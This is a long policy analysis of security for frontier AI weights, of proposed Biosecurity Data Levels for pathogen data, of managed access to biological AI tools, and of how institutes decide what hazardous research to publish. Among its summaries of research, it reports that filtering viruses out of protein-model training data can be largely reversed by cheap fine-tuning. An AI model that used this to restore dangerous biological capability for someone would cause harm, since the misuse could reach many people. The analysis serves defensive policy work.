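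**Anthropic.** The company named its AI Safety Levels after biosafety levels, but ASL-3 is a different standard from both BSL-3 and RAND's SL3. It first applied ASL-3 protections in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4, because it could not rule out that the model would give meaningful help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Eight days earlier, it had narrowed the range of attackers covered by the ASL-3 security standard. According to Anthropic's policy history (2026), the standard had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, and the change excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. RAND's SL3 covers insiders as senior as a member of the research team, so ASL-3 appears to require less protection against insiders.

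Anthropic's 2024 list of planned ASL-3 controls is close to RAND's ideas for SL3. It includes temporary access to weights, approval by several people and fake weights as bait for intruders. The company rewrote its policy in February 2026 and revised its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons in May. It now publishes Risk Reports, and the trust that helps choose its board can ask outside reviewers to examine them.

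**OpenAI.** The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines "High" as ability that could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, and "Critical" as ability that could open up new ones. High ability in biology triggers both security controls and safeguards against misuse. The 2025 framework did not specify responses to Critical ability, according to the critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. In August 2026, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that the company was preparing another version.

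In May, OpenAI (2026) published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it complies with Californian and EU rules. A model reaches the middle of the framework's three tiers if it gives people with basic technical training meaningful help to create a known biological or chemical threat. It reaches the top tier if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, or carry out the whole engineering process without a human. OpenAI describes its security as aligned with ISO 27001 and backed by SOC 2 Type II audits, and lists encryption, logging and approval by several people among its protections for weights. Since neither ISO 27001 nor SOC 2 specifies an attacker, this description does not translate into a RAND level.

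The September 2025 version of **Google DeepMind's** Frontier Safety Framework uses RAND's security levels directly. It recommends SL2 for a model that could give significant help with biological or similar weapons, and SL3 or SL4 for models that could greatly speed up or automate AI research. SL2 is low for a model that could contribute to mass harm, because RAND does not expect SL2 to stop a crime syndicate or a disgruntled employee.

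The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, and Meta refused. Signatories must assess biological weapons among other risks, but the security duty applies to every model the Act treats as posing systemic risk, regardless of its score in biology. Each signatory must state which attackers it aims to withstand, taking the model's abilities into account. These must include insiders and outsiders who do not work for a state, so the requirement is close to SL3, which an earlier draft of the code named as the minimum.

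| Framework | Level or standard | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | ASL-3, with some insiders excluded | Published policy and Risk Reports, plus any published outside review |
| OpenAI | ISO 27001 and SOC 2 Type II, with no RAND level attached | Certificates, and audit reports if the company shares them |
| Google DeepMind | SL2 recommended for biological ability | Published framework and model reports |
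| EU code | Defence against insiders and non-state outsiders | Little in public, though EU officials can demand documents |

These documents let outsiders check what a company has promised, but they give little evidence of whether a thief would succeed. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) asserted that no company then met SL3. Outsiders could not verify that claim, and some companies have since added protections. Companies have good reason to keep security details from attackers, so the practical solution is to have an inspector review the details and publish only a verdict. In a study of ways to check compliance, RAND suggests that a government could enforce standards for high-risk developers or approve companies for federal work, or an industry body could certify its members.

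### The cost to research

Opponents of high security levels argue that such levels slow research, and hardly anyone disputes this. In the work on know-how, experts on both sides generally accepted that strong security was needed and would be expensive, but they disagreed about whether the benefit was worth it for a given company. In 2024 some experts insisted that no more than a few dozen people should have access to a model's weights, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable.

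Stronger safeguards can delay development, as they did at OpenAI in 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that an incident involving the company's AI agents, and early signs that its Astra model was dangerously good at hacking, had made stronger safeguards more urgent. The company delayed its largest planned training run until the end of August. The delay was more about containing the model than preventing theft, but isolated networks and close monitoring help with both.

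A company that considers only its competitive position may reject SL4 even when the risk of theft is substantial, if stricter security would permanently slow its research. Suppose the slowdown is 10 per cent, or 1.2 months of progress a year, and a theft would wipe out the company's three-month lead over rivals. To make up for the lost progress, the security would have to cut the yearly chance of theft by 40 percentage points. With a 12-month lead, a cut of 10 points would be enough.

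The calculation leaves out everyone the stolen model might harm, and outsiders bear most of the loss, as with a funder's grant applications. It also treats the slowdown as fixed, although good design can reduce it. Interfaces that let researchers use weights without copying them spare most staff from the strictest rules, and the SL5 draft keeps much experimental work outside the enclaves. RAND's advice to get one level working properly before starting on the next also delays the most disruptive measures, except for buildings and other items that take years to put in place.

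### Open-weight models

The other objection is that protecting a model only briefly delays others from getting similar capabilities. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, and these open-weight models are close behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in November 2024 that the best open models were about a year behind. In October 2025, using a different measure that combines many tests, it estimated an average lag of about three months. Both estimates concern general ability, and either could be out of date. If an equally capable model will soon be free to download, a company seems to gain little by spending years and large sums on guarding its own.

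Falling costs strengthen the objection. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that, from 2012 to 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, matching a model that cost $200 million to train would cost about $70 million after one year and $25 million after two, even if computing prices stayed the same. Rivals can also train their own models on a closed model's answers, a method called distillation, without access to its weights.

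But a thief could have a model earlier than the published lag suggests. Epoch AI counts from a model's release, and companies often use a model internally before then. If a company keeps a model to itself for four months and open models match it three months after release, someone who steals it on the first day has it seven months before open models catch up. Governments and companies can use those months to test what the model makes possible and prepare defences.

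Dangerous biological ability may reach open models earlier or later than their three-month lag in general ability suggests. It may take longer if open developers remove hazardous material from their training data, or decide not to release a model that does badly in safety tests. A careless release may make it available sooner. The company has to test open models for biological ability, because a general benchmark will not show whether they have it.

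The lag also depends partly on security. A thief could eliminate the lag by publishing the weights, and leaked know-how would help every follower catch up. Companies that use the short lag to justify weak security may therefore be shortening the lag further.

Open models also do nothing to reduce the danger of sabotage. An intruder who secretly altered a model could affect everyone who relied on it, including the researchers building the next one. A company regularly replaces its best model, so a secure building protects each new one during the months when nobody else has anything equal to it. Comparing the building's cost with the short lead of a single model therefore understates its value.

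The objection is much stronger for older models, because there is little point in keeping a model secret when a better one is free to download. The EU code therefore exempts a model from its security duties if at least one openly available model is more capable. A company can apply a narrower version of that rule to biological risk. If tests show that an open model gives at least as much help with biological weapons as one of the company's older models, and the older model is no more dangerous in other ways, the company can move the older model to cheaper protection and use the space in its most secure building for its next model.

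## Holders of pathogen data and biological AI tools

Some AI models are trained on genetic sequences and laboratory measurements instead of ordinary text. They can predict a protein's shape or a mutation's effects, or generate designs for new proteins and stretches of DNA. Scientists use them to design medicines and vaccines, but a few of the models could also help someone make a pathogen more dangerous.

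Protecting the weights is the main defence for a large general-purpose model, but it does little for most biological tools, because developers usually publish the weights and the models are small enough for other people to retrain cheaply. Good data can be harder to get. Anyone can download the sequences of many known viruses, but finding out how a change to a virus affects its behaviour takes a laboratory, skilled staff and a lot of time. Scientists call such results functional data, and *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* identifies the lack of them as a current barrier to more capable models. A laboratory that never trains a model may therefore hold data that someone else needs to build a more capable one.

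### Models trained without viruses

The developers of two well-known models deliberately left viruses out of the training data. One of them, EvolutionaryScale, removed data related to viruses and some proteins from organisms on the US select agent list before it trained the open version of its protein model ESM3 (*Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1*). Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) report in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that this made the model substantially worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins but hardly any worse with other proteins.

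*Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026) describes Evo 2, a model trained on nine trillion DNA base pairs. Its developers excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include animals, plants and fungi, from its training data. The model then made poor predictions about human viruses. BioNews' *Evo 2 marks first year as the largest fully open biological AI* reports that it produced only random DNA when users asked it to generate such viruses.

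Anyone who downloads an open model can train it further, which is called fine-tuning. In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a medium-sized version of Evo 2 on the genomes of 110 viruses that infect humans. They also fine-tuned a control version on viruses that infect only bacteria, and kept back 12 human viruses for testing.

The measure was perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely letters the model is choosing between. DNA has four letters, so guessing gives a perplexity of 4. On the 110 viruses used for fine-tuning, median perplexity fell from 3.84 to 2.16. On the 12 new viruses, it fell only from 3.83 to 3.55. The control version, which was also fine-tuned, reached 3.73 on the new viruses, and the difference between the two versions was not statistically significant. Most of the improvement was therefore on genomes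 the model had already seen.

Another test measured how well the models could identify mutations that help the COVID-19 virus escape immunity, although none had been trained on that virus. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the original and control versions did no better than chance. The version fine-tuned on human viruses scored 0.59, and an existing specialised tool scored 0.8. Fine-tuning gave the model some ability, but much less than the specialised tool already offers. The result may be an underestimate, because Black and colleagues had to shorten the stretch of DNA that the model could process at once.

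Black and colleagues had no version of Evo 2 originally trained with the excluded viruses, so their results do not show how well the model would have done without the filtering. Maiwald and colleagues avoided this problem by training pairs of protein models, one with viral proteins and one without, at five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion weights. From the smallest size to the largest, the models trained with viral proteins gained 0.196 on a correlation scale for predicting the effects of viral mutations, while those trained without them gained 0.071, about a third as much. The gains on non-viral proteins were almost identical.

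However, fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored nearly all the lost performance, and even for the largest model it cost less than $80 of computing time. That figure excludes the work of finding the data, but most of the relevant protein data is already public. Filtering the training data therefore makes misuse less convenient but doesn't prevent it. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that controlling access to the models or to the data needed to retrain them may also be necessary.

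Both teams treated their results as a possible information hazard. Black and colleagues removed some details of their methods and did not publish their code, and Maiwald and colleagues withheld their models, their filtered data and their fine-tuning code. Both teams' tests measure how well a model predicts things about viruses, and nobody yet has a reliable way to convert such a score into an estimate of the risk of harm.

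Data controls would hinder science less if they could be narrow. When Maiwald and colleagues left out only some viral families, the damage was largely confined to those families, which suggests that controls on a few dangerous families could work without affecting the rest. *Compressing the collective knowledge of ESM into a single protein language model* gives a reason for caution, reporting that models refined only on human proteins improved more on viral proteins than on other non-human ones, and that the improvement carried over to ESM3. Some of the models had probably learned about viruses in their original training, so the refinement may have brought out existing knowledge instead of creating it. Yassif, writing for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, calls the necessary breadth of data controls a key open question.

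### The Biosecurity Data Levels

In February 2026, *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues) proposed five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs) for pathogen data, and a shorter version appeared in *Science*. A dataset's level depends on what an AI model could learn from it.

| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Access | Examples of added protection |
|---|---|---|---|
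| BDL-0 | Anything not covered below | Open, with optional monitoring | None |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in the genes and proteins of viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access | Access logs, alerts for unusual use, download limits |
| BDL-2 | Traits such as host range, for viruses from families that could cause pandemics in animals | Accredited identity | Physical security keys, hidden marks that help trace a leak |
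| BDL-3 | Traits such as transmissibility and virulence, for viruses from families likely to infect humans | Approval of each use | A trusted research environment, decoy records |
| BDL-4 | How variants from families likely to cause human pandemics become more dangerous than natural strains | Screening in advance | The same environment with facial recognition and fuller records of where data came from |

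Viral sequences alone would usually be BDL-1, but the same sequences could reach BDL-3 once someone links them to measurements of how the viruses behave. A research group could publish the sequences behind a simple login and store the measurements somewhere more secure, so that the measurements don't raise the rating of the sequences. But if both files use the same sample numbers, anyone who obtains both can link them again.

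A data level depends on what a model could learn from an experiment's results, so it does not correspond to a biosafety level, which depends on what could infect the staff. An experiment on one isolated viral protein may need little containment because the protein cannot infect anyone, yet its results could belong at BDL-3. An organisation that assigns its datasets the laboratory's biosafety level will therefore misclassify some of them.

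BDL-1 to BDL-4 also exclude data on bacteria and toxins, because they cover only viruses. As drafted, the scheme puts data on the anthrax bacterium in BDL-0, although the US government places the bacterium itself under its strictest security rules. Holders of data on bacteria or toxins therefore still have to make their own assessment. By contrast, BDL-1 includes new sequences of viruses that infect only plants, many of which are of no interest to an attacker.

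Most biological data stays open because open data speeds up research and lets other scientists check results. *Aligning innovation and security in AI-enabled biotechnology* credits large shared datasets with advances such as faster work on pandemic vaccines and treatments. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore place the vast majority of biological data in BDL-0 and want the other levels to be clear and narrow. Controls on a few datasets might also make it safer to publish models. If a malicious user can't get the data for fine-tuning, a developer has less reason to keep the weights secret.

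The rules cover only new data because, as Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* points out, nobody can recall a dataset that people have already downloaded. Restricting the official copy would inconvenience honest users without stopping anyone else from using an old one. The levels would therefore not have prevented the $80 fine-tuning, which used public sequences. Their value depends on whether the most dangerous abilities need functional data that laboratories have not yet produced or published.

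Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that this is an assumption, reasoning that cells and organisms are so complicated that sequences alone will seldom reveal how a virus behaves. But they point out that several models already use sequences alone to predict how well viruses survive and reproduce. If larger models can predict the rest of a virus's behaviour from ordinary sequence data, the taxonomy will need revision. They describe the levels as hypotheses and want researchers to test them by adding or removing particular datasets and measuring how a model's abilities change.

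Some of the proposed protections are closer to ready than others. A data holder can introduce access logs, download limits and security keys now. Alerts need a record of normal use before they can identify a suspicious download, such as a large one in an employee's last week. Hidden marks may not survive editing, and someone might plant them to incriminate an innocent user. Bloomfield and colleagues say that it may be impossible to keep sensitive data hidden from the people who work with it.

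Under the proposal, the US Congress would create an independent Pathogen Data Board to run the system. The scientist in charge of a project would classify its data before collecting any, and a committee would review the decision by a fixed deadline. Scientists could appeal. These provisions are meant to avoid problems seen with human genetic data, where NIH committees can take months to grant access and applicants have complained of arbitrary decisions. The rules would apply to private companies as well as government grantees. Other countries would have to adopt similar rules, since scientists can post data from anywhere.

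### How a trusted research environment works

Once a user has downloaded a dataset, its holder can do little to control it. A trusted research environment avoids this by keeping the data in one place and having users bring their programs to it. Medical researchers already work this way with patient records, for example through OpenSAFELY in England and the National COVID Cohort Collaborative in the United States. For pathogen data, the process would run roughly as follows:

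1. A researcher applies with a description of the project. The holder checks the researcher's identity and employer, and both researcher and employer sign an agreement on how they may use the data.
2. The holder makes available only the data that the project needs. Where possible, it provides summaries or calculated features in place of raw sequences.
3. The researcher sends a program into an isolated computer system, which accepts no incoming internet connections and allows only approved software.
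4. The program runs on the data, and the system records the job.
5. A reviewer checks the results for dangerous sequences, detailed methods and advice on improving a pathogen.
6. The researcher receives only the results that pass.

The reviewer would normally approve a table showing how accurate a model is, but would reject a list of the variants the model ranks as most dangerous. The reviewer needs to understand both privacy and biology, because a result that reveals nothing about any patient can still help someone misuse a virus.

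AI training makes the last two steps harder. An interviewee for an NTI report described a biological AI tool as a condensed form of its training data. Someone who takes the weights out of the environment may therefore take much of the protected data with them, and some models reproduce parts of their training data word for word. Bloomfield and colleagues propose barring users from exporting the raw weights of models trained on highly hazardous material. Users would have to run the model inside the environment or send it requests from outside.

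The existing medical environments show that many researchers can work under these rules, but they were not built for large-scale AI training, which would need special computing clusters or a partnership with a large cloud company. Few small laboratories could pay for this, so Bloomfield and colleagues propose that Congress fund a shared platform, with usage fees helping to cover its running costs. A laboratory with one sensitive dataset would do better to rent space on such a platform than to build its own.

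### Managed access to biological AI tools

A tool's developer faces a similar choice between giving users copies and letting them use the tool where it is hosted. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), published by NTI in January, matches the checks on users to the risk of the tool. It draws on six case studies, interviews with 15 other experts and a workshop.

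An API lets users send requests to a tool that runs on the host's computers. The host keeps the weights, can monitor for unusual use, and can refuse requests. Someone who downloads the full tool can remove its safeguards and pass it on. Carter and Butchello therefore apply stricter checks to downloads than to API use.

| Risk level | Example of a tool | Who may download it | Who may use it through an API |
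|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | Covers proteins or genomes from many forms of life, with no laboratory confirmation of its results | Identified, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Designs variants of one virus used in gene therapy | Legitimate users with a reason to need it | Identified, legitimate users |
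| 4, high | Learned from genomes of high-risk pathogens, with new experiments to confirm its results | Legitimate users with a specific project that requires it | Legitimate users with a reason to need it |

To rate a tool, the developer first compares it with a list of ways that eight types of biological tool could cause harm. Carter and Butchello adapted the list from work by RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. The developer then considers whether the tool was trained on new experimental data, whether it can produce designs unlike anything known, and whether it works across many organisms. Any of these may justify a higher level. Ideally, biosecurity experts would also judge how likely someone is to misuse the tool successfully, but many developers have no access to them.

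The framework has no scores or cut-offs, so two developers could rate similar tools differently. A developer who wants publicity or wide use also has a reason to choose the lower rating. An outside reviewer would be most useful for tools near the boundary between levels 1 and 2, because developers release level 1 tools to everyone and cannot recall them.

At level 2, the developer decides whether someone is legitimate by checking an email address or phone number and looking for a connection with a relevant institution or group. A work email address is one form of evidence, and a reasonable explanation may be enough for someone without one. At level 3, the developer confirms the person's identity with a call or an official document, and looks for publications, conference appearances or an employer whose work is relevant. At level 4, it also checks the project, for example by reading the grant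 documents or contacting a colleague who knows about the plans.

Carter and Butchello took their checks on software users largely from companies that make DNA to order. Those companies check customers more strictly when an order resembles part of a pathogen or toxin, and often ask an institution's biosafety officer to sign. The checks on software users are milder because a digital design is not yet a physical organism.

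Someone who has stolen a university email account may pass the level 2 check, so tool developers also benefit when universities use multi-factor authentication. At higher levels, the developer should find the colleague's contact details independently, because an impostor can supply a false referee. Like background checks on laboratory staff, these checks are unlikely to stop a respected scientist who secretly intends harm. The host has to rely on monitoring instead, which is much easier through an API than after a download.

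The checks could also exclude honest users. Established universities can easily prove that they are legitimate, but independent researchers and institutions in poorer countries may find this harder. Several of the experts interviewed for the framework wanted flexible criteria, and one wanted a person rather than software to make the decision. An API can help because it spares users the cost of powerful computers and much of the technical work. But some scientists may not want to give their names for fear of losing funding over their research interests, and foreign users may distrust a platform run by the US government.

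Small developers would struggle with the work of checking users. If 600 people a year asked to use a university laboratory's tool and each check took 20 minutes, the checks would take 200 hours a year, or five full working weeks. The laboratory would also have to pay for computing and legal advice, probably long after the original grant had ended. Carter and Butchello therefore recommend that funders support shared platforms, which could check a user once for many tools.

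### Safeguards on existing tools

Some organisations already control access to their models or data, often for commercial reasons. Google DeepMind lets anyone use its protein model AlphaFold 3 through an interface, but gives the weights only to academic and other non-commercial users. EvolutionaryScale offers ESM3 through an API and has released a smaller version openly for academic research. GISAID, a database of flu and other virus genomes, requires users to register with an institutional email address and accept its terms.

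Evo 2's developers filtered its training data but released its weights openly. On Carter and Butchello's scale, a model that covers all forms of life would be at least level 2, so only identified users should be able to download it. Black and colleagues' fine-tuning shows the weakness of relying on filtering alone.

These developers had to work out their own rules. Jassi Pannu, one of the researchers behind the data levels, told Axios that no expert-backed guidance identifies which data is risky, so some developers make their best guess. The proposal she helped to write warns that developers often release new biological models without basic safety assessments.

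### Would these controls have slowed the response to COVID-19?

Pannu argues that legitimate researchers should have access to risky data, but that nobody should post it where anyone can download it anonymously. She does not claim to know when AI will make such data dangerous, but she argues that it is worth trying to prevent the worst outcomes anyway, because people have repeatedly failed to predict what AI would be able to do.

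The case for openness is strongest in an emergency. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a post by a University of Virginia researcher who supports the data levels, applies them to early 2020. Scientists shared the first genome of the new virus openly on 10 January. Within weeks, laboratories around the world were studying how the virus attached to human cells, and Moderna and BioNTech were using the data to choose vaccine designs. Much of the laboratory work might have counted as BDL-3 or even BDL-4.

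Bloomfield and colleagues anticipated this problem and proposed lifting the restrictions on data about any pathogen causing a significant, ongoing outbreak. The version in *Science* suggests that expert panels could make such exceptions. However, according to the post on COVID-19, a panel in January 2020 would have had to decide before anyone knew how far the virus would spread, and might not yet have met.

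The delay would have depended heavily on what triggered the exemption. WHO declared an international emergency on 30 January, 20 days after the genome was released, and described the outbreak as a pandemic on 11 March, 61 days after the release. Moderna had settled on the sequence for its vaccine by 13 January, so an exemption triggered by either announcement would have come too late for that decision.

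But the genome would have been only BDL-1. If registration took a few minutes, as it does on many websites, the controls need not have delayed Moderna. Scientists later shared millions of coronavirus genomes through GISAID, which requires registration. Delay would have been more likely for the functional studies at BDL-3 and above, where a new user would have needed approval for each use. Those studies helped researchers understand which antibodies worked and how new variants might escape them.

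An exemption quick enough to help will sometimes release data about an outbreak that soon ends by itself. The data will stay public, and some of it may describe changes that make the virus more dangerous. One compromise would be to release genomes and measurements of naturally occurring strains automatically as soon as health authorities confirm spread between people. A panel could reverse the decision for later data. Results on deliberately enhanced variants would stay restricted, but vetted vaccine researchers could still use them.

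The proposed exemption also covers only the pathogen causing the outbreak, so restrictions on data about related pathogens would remain in force. Vaccine designers in 2020 relied on years of research into related coronaviruses. A data holder can prepare by approving the vaccine and diagnostic groups it would want to help in advance. It should include some in countries where outbreaks are likely to begin, and test the groups' logins once a year.

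## Policy institutes and testers of AI models

A policy institute can produce dangerous knowledge without a laboratory, because its reports often describe weaknesses that governments should fix. Access controls protect a report only until the institute publishes it, so the main security decision is what to write down and what to release.

Few rules help with that decision. US oversight applies mainly to federally funded research, as CSET's *Anticipating Biological Risk* points out, and much of it concerns experiments. In *Anonymous answers*, a set of interviews by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, one biosecurity expert says that people on government contracts use a classification guide to decide whether a newly found weakness is secret, and wants guidelines for researchers outside government too. Another expert, who found it surprisingly hard even to define the problem when entering the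 field, wants less secrecy.

### The Meselson Center's disclosure procedure

RAND's Meselson Center, which studies biological threats, wrote a procedure for deciding what to publish from its own research. Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity*, a working paper that has not been peer-reviewed. They concentrate on information that someone could use, with little or no modification, to cause serious, widespread harm. As evidence that publication matters, they cite al-Qaeda's deputy leader, who started an anthrax programme after studying Western biomedical publications. The programme never led to the large-scale attack he wanted.

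The center's researchers assess each project at several points:

1. **With the proposal.** The principal investigator completes a form of ten questions, usually in under 30 minutes. The first is whether the project is likely to discover a new type of information hazard, create a new example of a known type or make an existing hazard worse. An investigator who answers "yes" or "maybe" describes the information, the possible harm and who might cause it, then proposes ways to reduce the risk. The investigator also lists the benefits that the center would lose by dropping the work or restricting the results.
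2. **Before approval.** The center's leaders decide whether the project can go ahead and on what conditions.
3. **Within eight weeks of the start, and no later than the midpoint.** The investigator completes a second form of 16 questions, which takes about an hour. By then the researchers have a better idea of what they are finding.
4. **At the end, before publication.** The investigator completes both forms again. The leaders compare the answers with the earlier ones and look for hazards that nobody expected.

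An investigator who answers "no" to the first question can skip the follow-up questions about the hazard. Every approved project still needs the second form, which gives a second chance to catch a mistaken "no". An institute with 20 projects a year would spend about 30 hours on the first two forms, plus the leaders' time and a shorter repeat at the end.

The second form has eight scored questions. Four are about likelihood, scored from 1 ("almost no chance") to 5 ("almost certainly"), and four are about impact, scored from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). The researchers average each set, convert the averages into what the procedure calls "anchored" scores, and look up the pair on a five-by-five risk matrix. The matrix has four risk groups, each with a recommended outcome.

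| Risk group | The research | The results |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Goes ahead | No restrictions |
| Intermediate | Goes ahead | Public, but without hazardous parts such as methods or sensitive datasets |
| High | Goes ahead | Only for selected people who need to know |
| Critical | Does not go ahead | None |

Atanda and colleagues give the example of a study that scores 3 for likelihood and 2 for impact. This puts it in the intermediate group, so the center would do the research and publish the results without the methods or sensitive data. If the study compared how quickly 12 countries would notice an outbreak, the center could publish the weaknesses that most of the countries share and how to fix them, but not the ranking or the method behind it. It could give each government its own result privately.

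Even after the center removes the hazardous parts from the public report, they would still be in its drafts, datasets and interview notes. An attacker would want those files, so they belong in separate, well-protected storage.

Results in the high group are harder to protect because each recipient has a copy. If 15 people receive a report and each has a 2 per cent chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year is about 26 per cent. One expert who advised the center warned that information is very difficult to control once the government has it, even when officials share it only with people who need it.

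### How far to trust the matrix

Many organisations use risk matrices, which can mislead them. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) showed mathematically that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of risks, for example less than 10 per cent. Very different risks can get the same rating, and a smaller risk can get a higher rating than a larger one. When rarer events are more severe, a matrix can lead to decisions worse than random. Biological risks often follow this pattern, since minor accidents are common and pandemics are rare.

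Atanda and colleagues cite Cox and describe a related problem in their own matrix. It puts likelihoods of 0.01 per cent and 1 per cent in the same box, although one is a hundred times the other. They warn that very unlikely but severe events can end up in the intermediate group, along with the study in their example. The table shows how much can be lost by treating such studies alike. It assumes that misuse of study A or B would kill a million people and misuse of study C, which resembles the center's example, would kill ten.

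| Study | Chance of misuse | Deaths if misused | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01% | 1,000,000 | 100 |
| B | 1% | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| C | 50% | 10 | 5 |

Study B has a hundred times the expected harm of study A and 2,000 times that of study C. If all three are in the intermediate group, the matrix provides no basis for handling them differently. The lowest likelihood score also covers much more than the range from 0.01 to 1 per cent, because the center adapted its scale from one that US intelligence analysts use and merged the two lowest bands, which together reach 20 per cent. At a probability of 20 per cent, a study like A or B would have 200,000 expected deaths.

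Averaging causes another problem, much as adding does in Himmel's scoring. The scores are ordinal, so they show an order but not how far apart the steps are. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) lists arithmetic on such scores among 24 problems with risk matrices. A low average can hide one catastrophic answer. For example, three impact answers of 1 and one of 5 average 2, the same as four answers of 2.

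The impact scores also depend on questions that may be beyond the researchers' expertise, such as whether anyone could prevent misuse, detect it early or trace it. Atanda and colleagues recognise this and accept "I don't know" as an answer. They expect the center's leaders to examine these answers more closely, so the impact score is only as good as the leaders' own knowledge or the advice they get.

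Krisper would abandon matrices for fully quantitative methods. Julian Talbot (2018) defends matrices as a way to keep a risk workshop on track and start a robust discussion, which he thinks is sometimes more useful than the rating itself. His defence fits the Meselson procedure fairly well, because the leaders also read the investigator's written answers and treat the risk group as one consideration among several. But it gives no reason to trust where a matrix places a possible catastrophe. For unlikely but severe events, Atanda and colleagues themselves recommend calculating expected harm directly and comparing the study with other grave risks. An institute can make this automatic by sending any study with at least one impact answer of 5 for separate review, whatever the average.

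Expected harm is useful even when nobody knows whether the probability of misuse is 0.01 per cent or 1 per cent. Suppose publishing a study in full would save 1,000 lives through better defences, but misuse could kill a million people. Publishing it without the methods would still save 900 lives and would cut the chance of misuse by 90 per cent.

| Decision | Net lives saved if the chance of misuse is 0.01% | Net lives saved if it is 1% |
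|---|---|---|
| Publish in full | 900 | −9,000 |
| Publish without methods | 890 | −100 |
| Publish nothing | 0 | 0 |

Removing the methods leads to ten more deaths than full publication if the risk is low and 8,900 fewer if it is high, so it is clearly better unless the institute is almost certain that the risk is low. Publishing nothing is slightly better than removing the methods if the risk is 1 per cent, but much worse if it is 0.01 per cent. The result depends on the methods being much more useful to attackers than to defenders. If defenders need the methods to fix the problem, the institute can send them privately to the few people who would do the work.

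### Who makes the decision

The center's leaders make the final decision and can stop a project at any stage, even if it already has funding. For a new, severe or difficult hazard, they can convene a board of experts from inside and outside the organisation. In the procedure, this board is an "independent review entity", but the leaders choose when to consult it and do not have to follow its advice. Atanda and colleagues state that all decisions stay inside the center.

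This keeps hazardous details among few people and avoids long delays. It also leaves the decision to an organisation that benefits from publishing influential reports, and outsiders have little chance to notice a mistake. Atanda and colleagues acknowledge that self-regulation can fall short, and suggest that institutions log their decisions, appoint someone to monitor compliance and consider publishing anonymous case summaries or overall statistics. Statistics would show whether the leaders ever stop or restrict anything, but not whether they judged a particular report correctly. For the most severe hazards, an institute could therefore require the agreement of one outside expert with no stake in the publication.

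Adding reviewers does not necessarily improve the decision. At a workshop described in the National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025), James Diggans of the DNA manufacturer Twist Bioscience recounted the review of a report he had helped write. The report described how AI-designed changes to proteins could get past some of the systems that screen DNA orders. The reviewers disagreed widely, largely according to how much risk each would tolerate. The most cautious tended to have the most influence, because he and his co-authors removed information until every reviewer was satisfied.

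The effect grows with the number of reviewers. If each of five reviewers independently had a 20 per cent chance of objecting to a harmless paragraph, the paragraph would have a 67 per cent chance of being cut. This is the reverse of the unilateralist's curse, in which the least cautious of several groups decides for everyone by publishing. EvolutionaryScale, the developer of ESM3, asked its reviewers to concentrate on concrete, immediate risks, and they agreed fairly easily. The two reviews concerned different work, so the instruction may not explain why these reviewers agreed more easily, but it is easy to try. An institute can also ask reviewers to name the passage that worries them, who could use it and what it adds to public knowledge, then let one person weigh the answers.

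### What testers of AI models hold

Organisations that test AI models for biological ability also have to decide what to publish. They may have dangerous test questions and answers, detailed results, and access to models without safeguards. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), which links government bodies from ten members including the United States, Britain and the European Union, calls outside testers crucial to trusted adoption of AI. More organisations may therefore come to have such material and access.

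**Questions and answers.** The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) measures how well a model can solve practical problems in a virology laboratory. Its developer, SecureBio, is a non-profit that works to prevent pandemics. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 experts contributed more than 500 questions, of which 322 remained after review and testing. SecureBio left out a small amount of virology that it considered too hazardous and removed questions that non-experts could answer with a web search.

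Removing the easily searchable questions made the test better but also made the answers more sensitive, because a leak would add more to what is already public. SecureBio points out that the test covers only standard techniques that scientists use daily for beneficial research, so a single leaked answer would probably do little harm. The full answer key is more valuable, because it collects several hundred pieces of expert advice on dual-use methods and closely related ones. A tester can share questions with a partner and keep the answers on a separate system.

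The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a recent AI model, describes a newer version of the test, from July 2026, which has 279 questions and still excludes explicitly hazardous material. The report also covers the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, whose 100 text-only questions focus on pathogens that experts selected for their potential use as weapons. If the choice of pathogens in such a test goes beyond the lists that governments already publish, testers may need to protect that choice as well as the answers.

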